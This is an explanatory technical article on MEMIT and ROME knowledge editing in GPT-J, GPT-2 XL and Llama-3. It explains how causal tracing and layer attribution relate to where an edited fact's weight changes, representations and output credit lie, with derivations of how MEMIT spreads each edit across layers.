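# Causal tracing and layer attribution after multi-layer mass edits

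## Three meanings of "where a fact is stored"

Knowledge editing changes the facts that a language model produces by altering its weights directly, without retraining it. After such an edit, the model might complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball" instead of "basketball", while its answers about Kobe Bryant stay the same. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that inserts thousands of facts in one batch. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, MEMIT changes one matrix in each of layers 3 to 8 and nothing else.

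Anyone who has both copies of the model can therefore subtract one from the other and see exactly which matrices changed. Methods for locating facts in unedited models, when applied after a MEMIT edit, may pick out something other than the altered layers. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, edited facts one at a time in GPT-2 XL, where their MEMIT edits changed layers 13 to 17, and measured which components raised the score of the new answer. Most of the increase came from attention in the middle and late layers, although MEMIT does not edit attention weights.

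"Where a fact is stored" can mean the place where the weights changed, the place where the information is held while the model is running, or the component credited with producing the output. To tell these apart, readers need to know a little about how a transformer, the type of network behind all these models, gets from a prompt to an answer.

### From prompt to answer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors: 28 layers in GPT-J, 48 in GPT-2 XL. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron"). Neither part overwrites the vector at a token. Each adds its own output to it, so that for token $i$ and layer $l$

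$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP layer. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no computing of its own, and whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

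Only attention moves information between tokens, and in these models it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layer works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model takes the residual stream at the final token of the prompt, rescales it and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

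An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them, so its output, leaving out normalisation, is $m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}h)$. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the strength of the response sets how much of a matching value vector the layer adds to its output. Graduate students examined the 25 training passages that most activated each of 160 randomly chosen keys in a 16-layer model. They found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as passages ending in a time range or passages about television shows. However, a single memory cell (a key and its value) rarely determines the output. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer, and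 in at least roughly 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differs from the top-ranked word of every one of its cells.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) takes a coarser view, which MEMIT also adopts. It treats the whole output matrix $W_{out}$ as one linear memory. The key is the vector $k$ that enters this matrix, a pattern of activity across all the cells, and the value is the vector $W_{out}k$ that comes out.

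Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes one fact into one layer. It takes the key that the subject's name produces and uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer. It then adds a rank-one matrix (the product of one column vector and one row vector) to $W_{out}$ so that the key returns that value and the outputs for other keys change as little as possible. MEMIT solves a similar least-squares problem for many facts at once and spreads each fact's change over several layers.

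### Facts and the last subject token

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). The prompt expresses the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object. To test edits, the ROME paper also introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records built around false facts. A false object starts with a low probability, so an edit cannot look successful merely because the model already predicted that object. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a record with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", where the edit must replace Spain with Sweden. The records also contain paraphrases, for which the answer should change too, and prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which it should not.

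Much of the work on locating facts focuses on the last token of the subject's name, "Jordan" in the basketball example. Since information only travels forward, this is the earliest position at which the model has the whole name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this token in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. At each layer they converted its residual stream into a ranking of vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, the share fell by about 88% when they cancelled the outputs of the early MLP layers, but by less than 30% when they cancelled attention outputs instead.

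The early MLP layers load the subject's last token with facts about the subject, most of them irrelevant to the prompt. Later layers select the relevant fact. Blocking attention from the final token back to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, at least one attention layer's output at the final token had the model's eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. *MicroLens* (2026), a tool for inspecting and editing the residual stream, also showed this transfer from the subject to the final token and called it the "handoff".

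The last subject token is usually the important one, but in some prompts an earlier token is decisive. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi". Averaging over many prompts hides such cases.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which the ROME paper developed for facts, measures how much of the answer an internal state can restore after the experimenter has damaged the input. Hase and colleagues illustrate it on GPT-J with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which should continue with "Seattle". The procedure takes three runs of the same model.

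In the clean run the model processes the prompt as usual and the experimenter saves every internal state. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens ("The", "Space", "Need", "le") and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. The model can still tell that a city should come next, but the name of the building is gone, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001. The third run starts from the same noisy input. At one chosen token and layer, however, the experimenter overwrites the damaged state with the one from the clean run, and the remaining layers compute from there without further interference. Writing $v_{(t,l)}$ for the clean state at token $t$ and layer $l$, the tracing effect is

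$$\text{TE}(t,l) = p(o \mid s_{noise}, r, v_{(t,l)}) - p(o \mid s_{noise}, r)$$

with $s$, $r$ and $o$ the subject, relation and object. Hase and colleagues also divide this by the gap between the clean and the corrupted probability, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For the Space Needle the gap is 0.922, and a state that brought "Seattle" back up to 0.462 would score one half. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects.

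Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using noise three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings and ten noise samples per prompt. Corruption lowered the average probability of the right object by 18.6 percentage points. At the last subject token, restoring the single state at layer 15 recovered an average of 8.7 points, the most of any layer at that token. Effects were also strong at the final token in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from that token's final state.

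The residual stream at layer 15 is the sum of everything that layers up to 15 have added, so a large effect from restoring it shows that the information had arrived by layer 15, but not which layer supplied it. To find that layer, Meng and colleagues restored the output of one MLP layer at a time. The effects were negligible almost everywhere, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at once, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. With these windows, the MLP effect at the last subject token reached 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Hase and colleagues use windows of five by default. A peak "at layer 17" in such a plot therefore refers to a run of layers with 17 near its middle. Probability does not rise in proportion to the restored vectors, so a window's effect can differ from the sum of its layers' separate effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards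 Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared window effects with these sums and found that windows give more pronounced peaks.

In another variant, the experimenter restores the residual stream at one layer but freezes the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted form. In GPT-2 XL, this removed the effect of states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect of states in higher layers. The low-layer states evidently contain the subject's name, which later MLP layers still have to turn into facts. In GPT-J, the difference between the frozen and unfrozen versions shrinks after layer 8, so Meng and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8 for MEMIT to edit.

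The size of a tracing peak also depends on how the input is damaged. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of matched prompts and replaced the subject with another real one ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower") instead of adding noise. On GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times as high, and the clear peak around layer 16 hardly stood out when they swapped subjects. They suspect that noise puts the model in states unlike those produced by ordinary text, but they do not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave more concentrated effects than noise. Other evidence, including the cancelling experiments above, supports the general finding that early and middle MLP layers matter at the subject, but the sharpness of the peak is much less certain.

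### Layer attribution

Layer attribution leaves the computation as it is and splits up the final score. It uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the final token, the vector $x$ that leaves the last layer equals the embedding $e$ plus all the attention outputs and all the MLP outputs at that token. If $w_y$ is the unembedding vector for a word $y$ (with the fixed weights of the final normalisation folded in) and $\rho$ is the factor by which that normalisation shrinks $x$, then, ignoring constant terms,

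$$\text{logit}(y) = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w_y \cdot e + \sum_l w_y \cdot a^l + \sum_l w_y \cdot m^l\Big)$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the score of $y$, and it can be negative. The terms add up only because $\rho$ stays at its value from the actual run, a condition that *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) states explicitly. Actually removing a component would also change $\rho$ and the inputs of every later layer.

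The related logit lens applies the same projection to the running total after layer $l$ instead of to what layer $l$ added. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens shows where an answer becomes visible, while attribution shows which component produces it.

Cao and colleagues use a version that works with log-probabilities:

$$C_{l,c}(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c_l) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

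Here $h$ is the residual stream at the final token just before component $c$ of layer $l$, and $c_l$ is that component's output. The probabilities come from projecting $h$ and $h + c_l$ directly onto the vocabulary. When attention and MLP layers alternate, each component starts from the state the previous one produced, so the scores add up to the final log-probability minus the log-probability from the embedding alone. Subtracting a component's score in the original model from its score in the edited model gives its contribution to the new answer's gain in log-probability.

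The sum covers only the final token, which matters greatly for edits because the MLP output at "Jordan" is not one of its terms. That output can reach the answer only through an attention layer that reads the residual stream at "Jordan" and adds something at the final token, and the decomposition then credits the attention layer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that its own direct decomposition credits the last component that wrote the signal, and that finding the source takes separate experiments. Splitting an attention head's contribution by the token it came from, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) does for factual recall, is a partial remedy. It can show that a late attention head drew "baseball" from the subject's position, but not which layer put the information there.

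Attribution has two further weaknesses. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which a component can appear to contribute to an answer even though later components erase its output. Projecting onto the vocabulary also works badly for low layers. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, the top word of a value vector almost never matched the continuation expected from its key until layer 11. An early MLP layer can add a vector that later layers use but that looks like noise when translated directly into words.

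### The three locations

Suppose MEMIT has written (Michael Jordan, plays sport, baseball) into GPT-J. The weights changed in the output matrices of MLP layers 3 to 8. This location is a property of the parameters, so it is the same whether or not the model is running. The whole batch shares it, since every inserted fact alters the same six matrices.

The place where the information is carried is a combination of a token and a layer, and it exists only during a forward pass. For this edit, the change should build up in the residual stream at "Jordan" from layer 3 to layer 8. It can then remain there through layers that MEMIT never altered, until attention copies the relevant part to the final token. Causal tracing on the residual stream measures this kind of location. Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects hardly predict edit success (how far an edit raises the probability of the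 new object). They concluded that tracing concerns where information is "carried in representations", and that the best place to intervene is a separate question.

A component gets credit for the output if what it adds at the final token raises the score of "baseball". If recall follows its normal route, these components will mostly be later attention layers. The edit leaves their weights unchanged but alters the residual stream they read at "Jordan", which changes their output.

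The weight change, the information and the credit can all be in the same layer, as they would be if someone edited the last MLP layer to respond to the final token of the prompt. MEMIT separates them because it edits early layers to change their output at the subject. An edit at layers 3 to 8 is therefore compatible with both a strong tracing effect at layer 12 and a high attribution score for attention at layer 20.

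## How MEMIT divides each fact among several layers

MEMIT changes matrices in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, but that range doesn't show how much of a given fact each matrix holds. Checking whether tracing or attribution picks out the right layer requires knowing each layer's share. Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT so that the layers would contribute approximately equal shares, but in practice the shares can be very unequal. In Llama-3-8B, the last of five edited layers contributes slightly more than the other four together.

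### The edited range

Meng and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J because freezing the corrupted MLP outputs at the last subject token changes the causal tracing results much less after layer 8. They averaged this test over 501 true statements. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not shift the tracing curve, which suggests that attention at this token is not decisive in recalling the fact.

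ROME used the same kind of test to pick a single layer. MEMIT uses the whole range because every MLP layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so several small additions can replace one large one. Meng and colleagues also expected smaller changes to each matrix to make the edit more robust. They compared five sets of layers, and the larger sets did better on edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated facts. Edits to late MLP layers or to attention weights did considerably worse.

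These comparisons support editing in this general region, but they do not show that layer 3 or layer 8 is the right boundary for any particular fact. The range comes from an average over many statements, and MEMIT applies it to every fact in the batch.

Hase and colleagues count GPT-J's layers from 1 and give MEMIT's range as 4 to 9, whereas the MEMIT paper counts from 0 and lists the same six matrices as 3 to 8. Likewise, ROME's default layer in GPT-J is 6 when counting from 1 and 5 when counting from 0.

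### The target change

MEMIT first works out what the edit should achieve, without changing any weights. Let $L$ be the last edited layer (8 in GPT-J), and let $h_i^L$ be the residual stream at the last subject token of fact $i$ after that layer. Gradient descent looks for a vector $\delta_i$ which, added to $h_i^L$ while the model is running, makes the new object $o_i$ likely:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log \mathbb{P}_{G(h_i^L\, +\!=\, \delta)}\big[o_i \mid x_j \oplus p_i\big]$$

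Here $G$ is the model, $p_i$ is the prompt ("Michael Jordan plays the sport of") and $x_1,\dots,x_P$ are random pieces of text placed before it so that the result does not depend on a single context. The vector $\delta_i$ is the target change, and $z_i = h_i^L + \delta_i$ is the state that the edited model should reach at layer $L$. On GPT-J the search takes 25 steps and keeps the length of $\delta_i$ below three quarters of the length of $h_i^L$. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the objective that also penalizes changes to the model's predictions on a general prompt about the subject.

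This step determines only the total change at layer 8. Any combination of additions from layers 3 to 8 that brought the state to $z_i$ would work equally well. How to divide the total among the layers is therefore a design decision, and the search for $\delta_i$ gives no reason to divide it evenly.

### One pass through the layers

MEMIT then edits the layers in ascending order. At each layer $l$ it does the following for the whole batch:

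1. It runs the model with all the changes made so far and reads off the current $h_i^L$ for every fact.
2. It collects the key $k_i^l$, which is the input to the layer's output matrix at the last subject token, averaged over the random prefixes.
3. It divides what is still missing at layer $L$ by the number of layers not yet edited, counting the current one:
$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$
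4. It computes a weight change $\Delta^l$ so that the key $k_i^l$ returns approximately $r_i^l$ more than before, and adds this change to the matrix.

The fourth step is a least-squares problem. Leave out the layer index and write $W$ for the output matrix. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys that the layer already handles and those of $M_0$ the values it should keep returning for them. The columns of $K$ are the keys of the $u$ new facts, and the columns of $M$ are their new values, $Wk_i + r_i$. MEMIT minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together:

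$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K - M\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^T + KK^T) = M_0K_0^T + MK^T$$

The derivation assumes that pretraining has already made $W$ the best fit to the old pairs, which means $WK_0K_0^T = M_0K_0^T$. Subtracting this and writing $R = M - WK$ for the matrix whose columns are the assigned residuals $r_i$, one obtains

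$$\Delta = RK^T(C_0 + KK^T)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^T$$

Nobody has a list of the old keys, but the formula needs only $C_0$, which summarises how they vary together. Meng and colleagues estimate it as $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^T$ over 100,000 samples from Wikipedia text. $\lambda$, which is 15,000 for GPT-J, sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. Raising $\lambda$ preserved more of the model's original behaviour, but fewer edits succeeded.

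The order of the layers matters because a change at layer 3 alters the input to every layer above it. When MEMIT collects the keys for layer 6, layers 3 to 5 already have their final weights, and no later edit in the pass can affect layer 6's input at the subject. The keys are therefore the ones the finished model will produce.

### The six-layer case

Suppose that every layer writes exactly what MEMIT assigns to it and each addition reaches layer 8 unchanged. Layer 3 receives one sixth of $\delta$, which leaves five sixths. Layer 4 receives one fifth of the remainder, which is again one sixth of $\delta$. The pattern continues up to layer 8, where the divisor is 1 and the layer receives the last sixth. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024) derive the general result in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, showing that with $n$ layers, a perfect fit and no interaction,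 each layer writes $\delta/n$.

The changing divisor has caused some confusion. *MetaKE* describes the rule as running a new forward pass, then giving the current layer an equal portion of the remaining displacement. However, *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the division a "linear decay", and *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) computes the residual once and takes the formula to give the layer nearest to $L$ the largest share. If MEMIT never updated the residual, it would be a different algorithm, in which the six layers would receive $\frac{1}{6}, \frac{1}{5}, \frac{1}{4}, \frac{1}{3}, \frac{1}{2}$ and all of $\delta$, which add up to 2.45 times the target change.

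Now suppose each layer writes only 80% of the change assigned to it, and what it writes still reaches layer 8 without loss. All numbers in the table are fractions of $\delta$.

| Layer | Remaining before the edit | Divisor | Assigned | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 5 | 0.173 | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.728 | 4 | 0.182 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 0.582 | 3 | 0.194 | 0.155 |
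| 7 | 0.427 | 2 | 0.214 | 0.171 |
| 8 | 0.256 | 1 | 0.256 | 0.205 |

Each layer's shortfall goes back into the remainder and raises the assignments of the layers above. As a result, layer 8 writes about one and a half times as much as layer 3, even though every layer has the same 80% fit. No layer comes after layer 8 to make up its shortfall, so 0.051 of the target change is never written.

A fit below 100% is built into the method. For a batch with only one fact, the formula for $\Delta$ simplifies to

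$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{1+q}\, r, \qquad q = k^TC_0^{-1}k$$

$q$ is large when the key is unlike the keys the layer normally receives. The fit is 50% at $q = 1$ and 80% at $q = 4$, and no finite $q$ makes it perfect. Since $C_0$ is proportional to $\lambda$, doubling $\lambda$ halves $q$. The fit also depends on the subject's key, so two facts in one batch can have different shares at the same layer. ROME avoids the imperfect fit by requiring the new key to return the new value exactly.

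### Shares in real models

Chen and colleagues point out that an exact division requires a perfect fit at each layer and lossless transport of each change to the last layer. They measured the shortfall in Llama-3-8B, editing layers 4 to 8 with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that divides the target change in the same way but confines each weight change to directions that should leave existing knowledge intact. The edit at each layer produced about half of the change assigned to it, and after all five layers about 0.33 of the original residual remained. If transport had been lossless, these half-complete edits would have left 0.25, so some of the change must also have been lost on the way to the last layer.

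Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, measured this second loss for MEMIT itself, after editing 2,000 CounterFact facts into the same model. They compared the direction of the vector that each layer adds with the direction of the resulting change at layer 8. The cosine between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.34 for layer 4, 0.41 for layer 5, 0.54 for layer 6 and 0.72 for layer 7. Intermediate layers respond to the added vector and change its direction, and this effect grows with the distance to layer 8.

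They also recorded the length of the residual remaining after each layer, as a fraction of its original length. In the calculation for the last row of the table, each layer writes half of its assignment, and the part that counts at layer 8 is this amount multiplied by the cosine.

| Residual left after editing layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly even division | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
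| Measured by Liu and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Half written, then turned aside | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The calculation takes the figure of one half from AlphaEdit and assumes that additions keep their length as they pass through later layers, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the two losses together seem enough to explain why the early layers contribute so little. The first two layers reduced the residual by 0.09 in total, and the last one reduced it by 0.33. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, likewise found that the shares of distant layers do little on their own.

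The vector a layer writes therefore differs in size from the change it produces at layer 8. In the calculation, layer 4 writes a vector one tenth as long as $\delta$, but this brings the state at layer 8 only about 0.03 closer to the target. The written vector, or layer share, equals $\Delta^l k_i^l$. The change at layer 8 is the difference in $h_i^L$ between two successive steps of the pass. An experimenter can save both while running the edit and use them as ground truth for testing any method of locating the fact afterwards. The "even spread" in MEMIT's description is an aim, so it cannot be used as ground truth.

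The list of altered matrices is an even poorer guide to how an edit is divided among layers. Liu and colleagues also proposed a variant that optimises the target at the first edited layer and obtains the later targets from a forward pass. It left a residual of 0.37 after layer 4 and 0.03 after layer 8. This variant and MEMIT change the same five matrices in Llama-3-8B, but the variant makes most of its edit in layer 4 and MEMIT in layer 8.

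An edit can succeed even when much of the residual remains. In Liu and colleagues' test, MEMIT left 0.36 and still had a success rate of 97.4% on the edited prompts. When they edited only layer 8, 0.55 was left and the rate was 76.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a safety margin, since existing methods push the target state further than the new answer requires. Jiang and colleagues instead repeat the pass for facts that are still too far from their targets, so a fact's share at a layer is the sum of what the layer gained over all the passes.

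### One term for each fact

All the facts in a batch share the same six weight changes, but the formula makes it possible to separate them. Chen and colleagues write it as $\Delta = RB$ with $B = K^T(C_0 + KK^T)^{-1}$. Let $b_i^T$ be row $i$ of $B$. Then

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{u} r_i b_i^T$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix for one fact. The column $r_i$ is the direction in which the fact changes the layer's output, and the row $b_i^T$ determines how strongly a given input triggers that change. For an input key $k$, fact $i$ adds $(b_i \cdot k)\,r_i$ to the output. An experimenter who has kept the keys, the residuals and $C_0$ can compute the term for "Michael Jordan plays baseball" at layer 5 with a few matrix operations.

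These terms are exact, but they depend on the rest of the batch. The matrix $KK^T$ inside the inverse is computed from the keys of all the new facts, so adding one more fact changes every row of $B$. The Jordan term in a batch of 10,000 therefore differs from the weight change MEMIT would have produced for that fact alone.

The matrix $\Delta$ by itself does not reveal the terms. With two facts,

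$$r_1b_1^T + r_2b_2^T = (r_1 + r_2)\,b_1^T + r_2\,(b_2 - b_1)^T$$

The two sides are the same matrix, split into different pairs of outputs and triggers. The same ambiguity exists for any number of facts. Large batches add another obstacle. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 entries, so $\Delta$ has rank at most 4,096, and a standard matrix factorisation cannot yield 10,000 independent components. Knowing the keys removes the ambiguity if no key is a linear combination of the others, because $B$ is then fixed and $R$ follows from $\Delta$.

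The size of the weight changes does not show how a fact is divided among the layers. Layer $l$ writes $\Delta^l k_i^l$ for fact $i$, which depends on how well the key $k_i^l$ matches the rows of $B$. A layer's matrix may therefore have changed a lot overall while its output for Michael Jordan changed little.

### Overlapping keys

When the model processes fact $j$, the layer's new output has two parts:

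$$\Delta k_j = r_j\,(b_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} r_i\,(b_i \cdot k_j)$$

The first part is the fact's own term. The second is interference, the sum of what all the other inserted facts add on the same prompt.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, analysed the same effect for edits made one after another with ROME's formula. In their derivation, the edit of fact $i$ shifts the output for key $k_j$ by a multiple of its own change in value, with the coefficient

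$$p(k_i, k_j) = \frac{k_i^TC^{-1}k_j}{k_i^TC^{-1}k_i}$$

where $C$ plays the role of $C_0$. The coefficient is 1 for identical keys. It is 0 only if the keys are perpendicular after whitening, a rescaling that removes correlations between entries and gives every direction the same variance. Hu and colleagues found overlap in every layer of every model they examined, including GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama-3. Most coefficients were close to zero, but a few were large, and larger models tended to have less overlap. Each fact thus interferes with most others only slightly and with a few strongly.

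MEMIT solves for the whole batch at once, so it can adjust each term to offset some of the overlap. It cannot do this when two keys are identical, as happens when two facts have the same subject. MEMIT computes the key from the subject's name and the random prefixes, before the model has read the relation. If a batch changes both Michael Jordan's sport and his place of birth, the two facts have the same key but need different additions to the output. A matrix returns only one vector for one key. In the simplest case, with no other facts in the batch, this vector is

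$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{1+2q}\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

For large $q$ this approaches the average of the two residuals, so each prompt receives half of its own change and half of the other fact's. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) tested this by giving all the facts in a batch the same subject. Edit success dropped sharply with only two facts and fell below 50% with ten. When the subjects were distinct, batch size made almost no difference.

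Interference also makes it harder to assign each fact a location. On a prompt about Michael Jordan, layer 5 may add a vector that contains small contributions from thousands of other edits. Tracing and attribution measure the effect of the whole vector, so a strong result at layer 5 does not prove that all of the signal for "baseball" came from the Jordan edit. With the saved keys and residuals, one can calculate the Jordan edit's contribution separately from that of the other edits.

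### Large batches and long sequences

The test that made MEMIT known in 2022 inserted 10,000 real facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. The unedited model already gave the right answer as its top prediction in 26.4% of cases. MEMIT raised this to 96.7%, while ROME, applied to one fact after another, lowered it to 21.0%. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at about 27% with MEMIT and fell to 0.9% with ROME.

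MEMIT achieved this by inserting the whole set in one batch. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) instead used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time. The model slowly forgot earlier edits, then lost them abruptly after about 1,400 edits. Over the same period, the edited matrices drifted from their original values and jumped suddenly at the point of collapse. Smaller batches can also cause problems. For 2,000 CounterFact facts edited in 20 successive batches, Chen and colleagues list MEMIT's success rate as 98.6% on GPT-J but only 65.7% on Llama-3-8B.

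A sequence of batches also makes the saved shares less reliable. Within one pass, the keys at layer 6 are final because the layers below it have already been edited. A second batch changes those lower layers, so a fact from the first batch now has a different key at layer 6. The second batch also adds another $\Delta$ at layer 6. Measuring the layer's current share of an older fact requires running the final model on the fact's prompt, collecting the current key and multiplying it by the layer's total weight change.

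## What causal tracing can recover from an edited model in principle

Suppose MEMIT has written thousands of facts into GPT-J, including (Michael Jordan, plays sport, baseball). If causal tracing could recover where this fact is stored, its results would match each layer's share of the edit, as recorded when the edit was made. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this comparison for a mass-edited model, so predictions must rely on the equations of the edit and experiments on related problems.

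Standard causal tracing should show that the new answer depends on the state at "Jordan", but not how much each of layers 3 to 8 contributed to it. Comparing the edited model with the original can come much closer to measuring each layer's contribution, and it takes less compute.

### What noise does to an edit

MEMIT ties the new answer to a key, the input to each edited matrix at "Jordan". Noise on the name changes this key from $k$ to some other vector $\tilde k$. The Jordan term of the weight change adds $(b\cdot k)\,r$ to the layer's output in the clean run and $(b\cdot\tilde k)\,r$ in the corrupted run. The fraction of the edit that survives the noise is therefore

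$$c = \frac{b\cdot\tilde k}{b\cdot k}$$

For a batch of one fact, $c$ is the overlap coefficient that Hu and colleagues computed for pairs of subjects, with the noisy name as the second subject. Strong noise should bring $c$ close to zero, so the edit has almost no effect and "baseball" loses its advantage. If $c$ is 0.2 at every edited layer, the corrupted run still contains a fifth of the inserted change, and the trace can measure only the return of the other four fifths.

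In a mass-edited model, the noisy key may also overlap with the keys of other inserted facts. If some of those facts also have "baseball" as their new object, the overlap would raise the probability of "baseball" in the corrupted run for reasons unrelated to Jordan.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping the subject for another real one with the same number of tokens wherever possible. One reason is that noise can disturb the attention heads that read the answer as well as the information they read. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must choose the correct name from two. Restoring the heads that steer this choice recovered the full difference between the two names' scores after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise.

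Swapping the subject works well for edited facts. CounterFact lists neighbouring subjects, so the experimenter could replace "Michael Jordan" with a basketball player whose name has the same number of tokens. The contrast between "baseball" and "basketball" is then well defined in both runs. The replacement must not be in the edited batch, since its own edit would then take effect.

### Early states and later layers

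Now the experimenter restores the clean state at "Jordan" after layer 2, before any edited layer. This state contains the name but none of the inserted change. In GPT-J, the attention and MLP parts of a layer both read the state that the previous layer left, so layer 3 receives exactly its clean key and writes its full share of the change.

Layers 4 to 8 also receive nearly clean keys. The remaining difference comes from attention at "Jordan", which still takes input from the corrupted "Michael". This difference should be small, since attention at this token had little effect in the freezing tests by Meng and colleagues. The trace would then show a large effect at layer 2, although the whole fact is stored in higher layers.

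Let $s^j$ be the share written by layer $j$. After restoration at layer $l$, the state at layer 8 is

$$h^8 = h^l + \sum_{j=l+1}^{8}\left(a^j + m^j\right)$$

In an ordinary trace, the later MLP outputs $m^j$ return almost to their clean values, including their shares $s^j$. The inserted part of $h^8$ is then about $s^3+\dots+s^8$ whichever layer the experimenter restored. The curve should therefore be high before the edited range and stay roughly level through it. It should fall only in higher layers, after attention has copied from the corrupted state.

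The level stretch can begin only after the model has assembled the subject's name at the name's last token. Meng and colleagues saw strong attention effects at that token in GPT-J's earliest layers, which they think reflect this assembly. In GPT-J, that leaves few layers between the point where the name is complete and the start of the edit at layer 3.

Freezing the MLP outputs at their corrupted values removes most of this problem. With the later MLP outputs frozen, the inserted part of $h^8$ is only $s^3+\dots+s^l$, plus whatever survived the noise. The curve then shows the cumulative share, and the change at each layer shows what that layer added.

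Freezing removes more than the edit, though, because the MLP layers at "Jordan" also supply ordinary information about him. The target change was optimised for a state that includes this information. A rising frozen curve therefore reflects growth in both the inserted change and everything else the model retrieves about Jordan. It helps to freeze only layers 3 to 8, and to suppress only what the weight change adds there, which can be done by using the original matrices above layer $l$.

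Even a frozen curve that levels off at layer 8 would not prove that tracing had found the edit, because ordinary recall produces a similar pattern in the unedited model. That pattern is why MEMIT edits these layers. To distinguish the edit from ordinary recall, the experimenter would need to run the same trace of "basketball" in the original model or edit an unusual range of layers.

The layer where a trace peaks can also depend on words that come after the subject. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring where models hold facts, traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three prompts and found peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. The prompts with peaks at 16 and 20 both begin "The Eiffel Tower". Later tokens can't affect the states at earlier ones, so in the clean runs every state at "Tower" is identical for these two prompts. The four-layer difference must come from how the model uses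 those states when it processes the rest of the prompt. If MEMIT had inserted this fact, each layer's share of the edit would also be identical for both prompts, but the peak would still move.

### Windows as wide as the edit

Restoring one MLP output at a time would avoid attributing the effects of the layers above an early state to that state. But restoring a single output usually has such a small effect that many studies, such as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), restore several together.

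With the ROME paper's ten-layer windows, each window plotted at layers 3 to 7 in GPT-J covers all six edited layers. The trace should therefore have a flat top five layers wide, whatever each layer's share. Windows plotted as high as layer 12 still include layer 8, so the effect also extends well past the edited layers.

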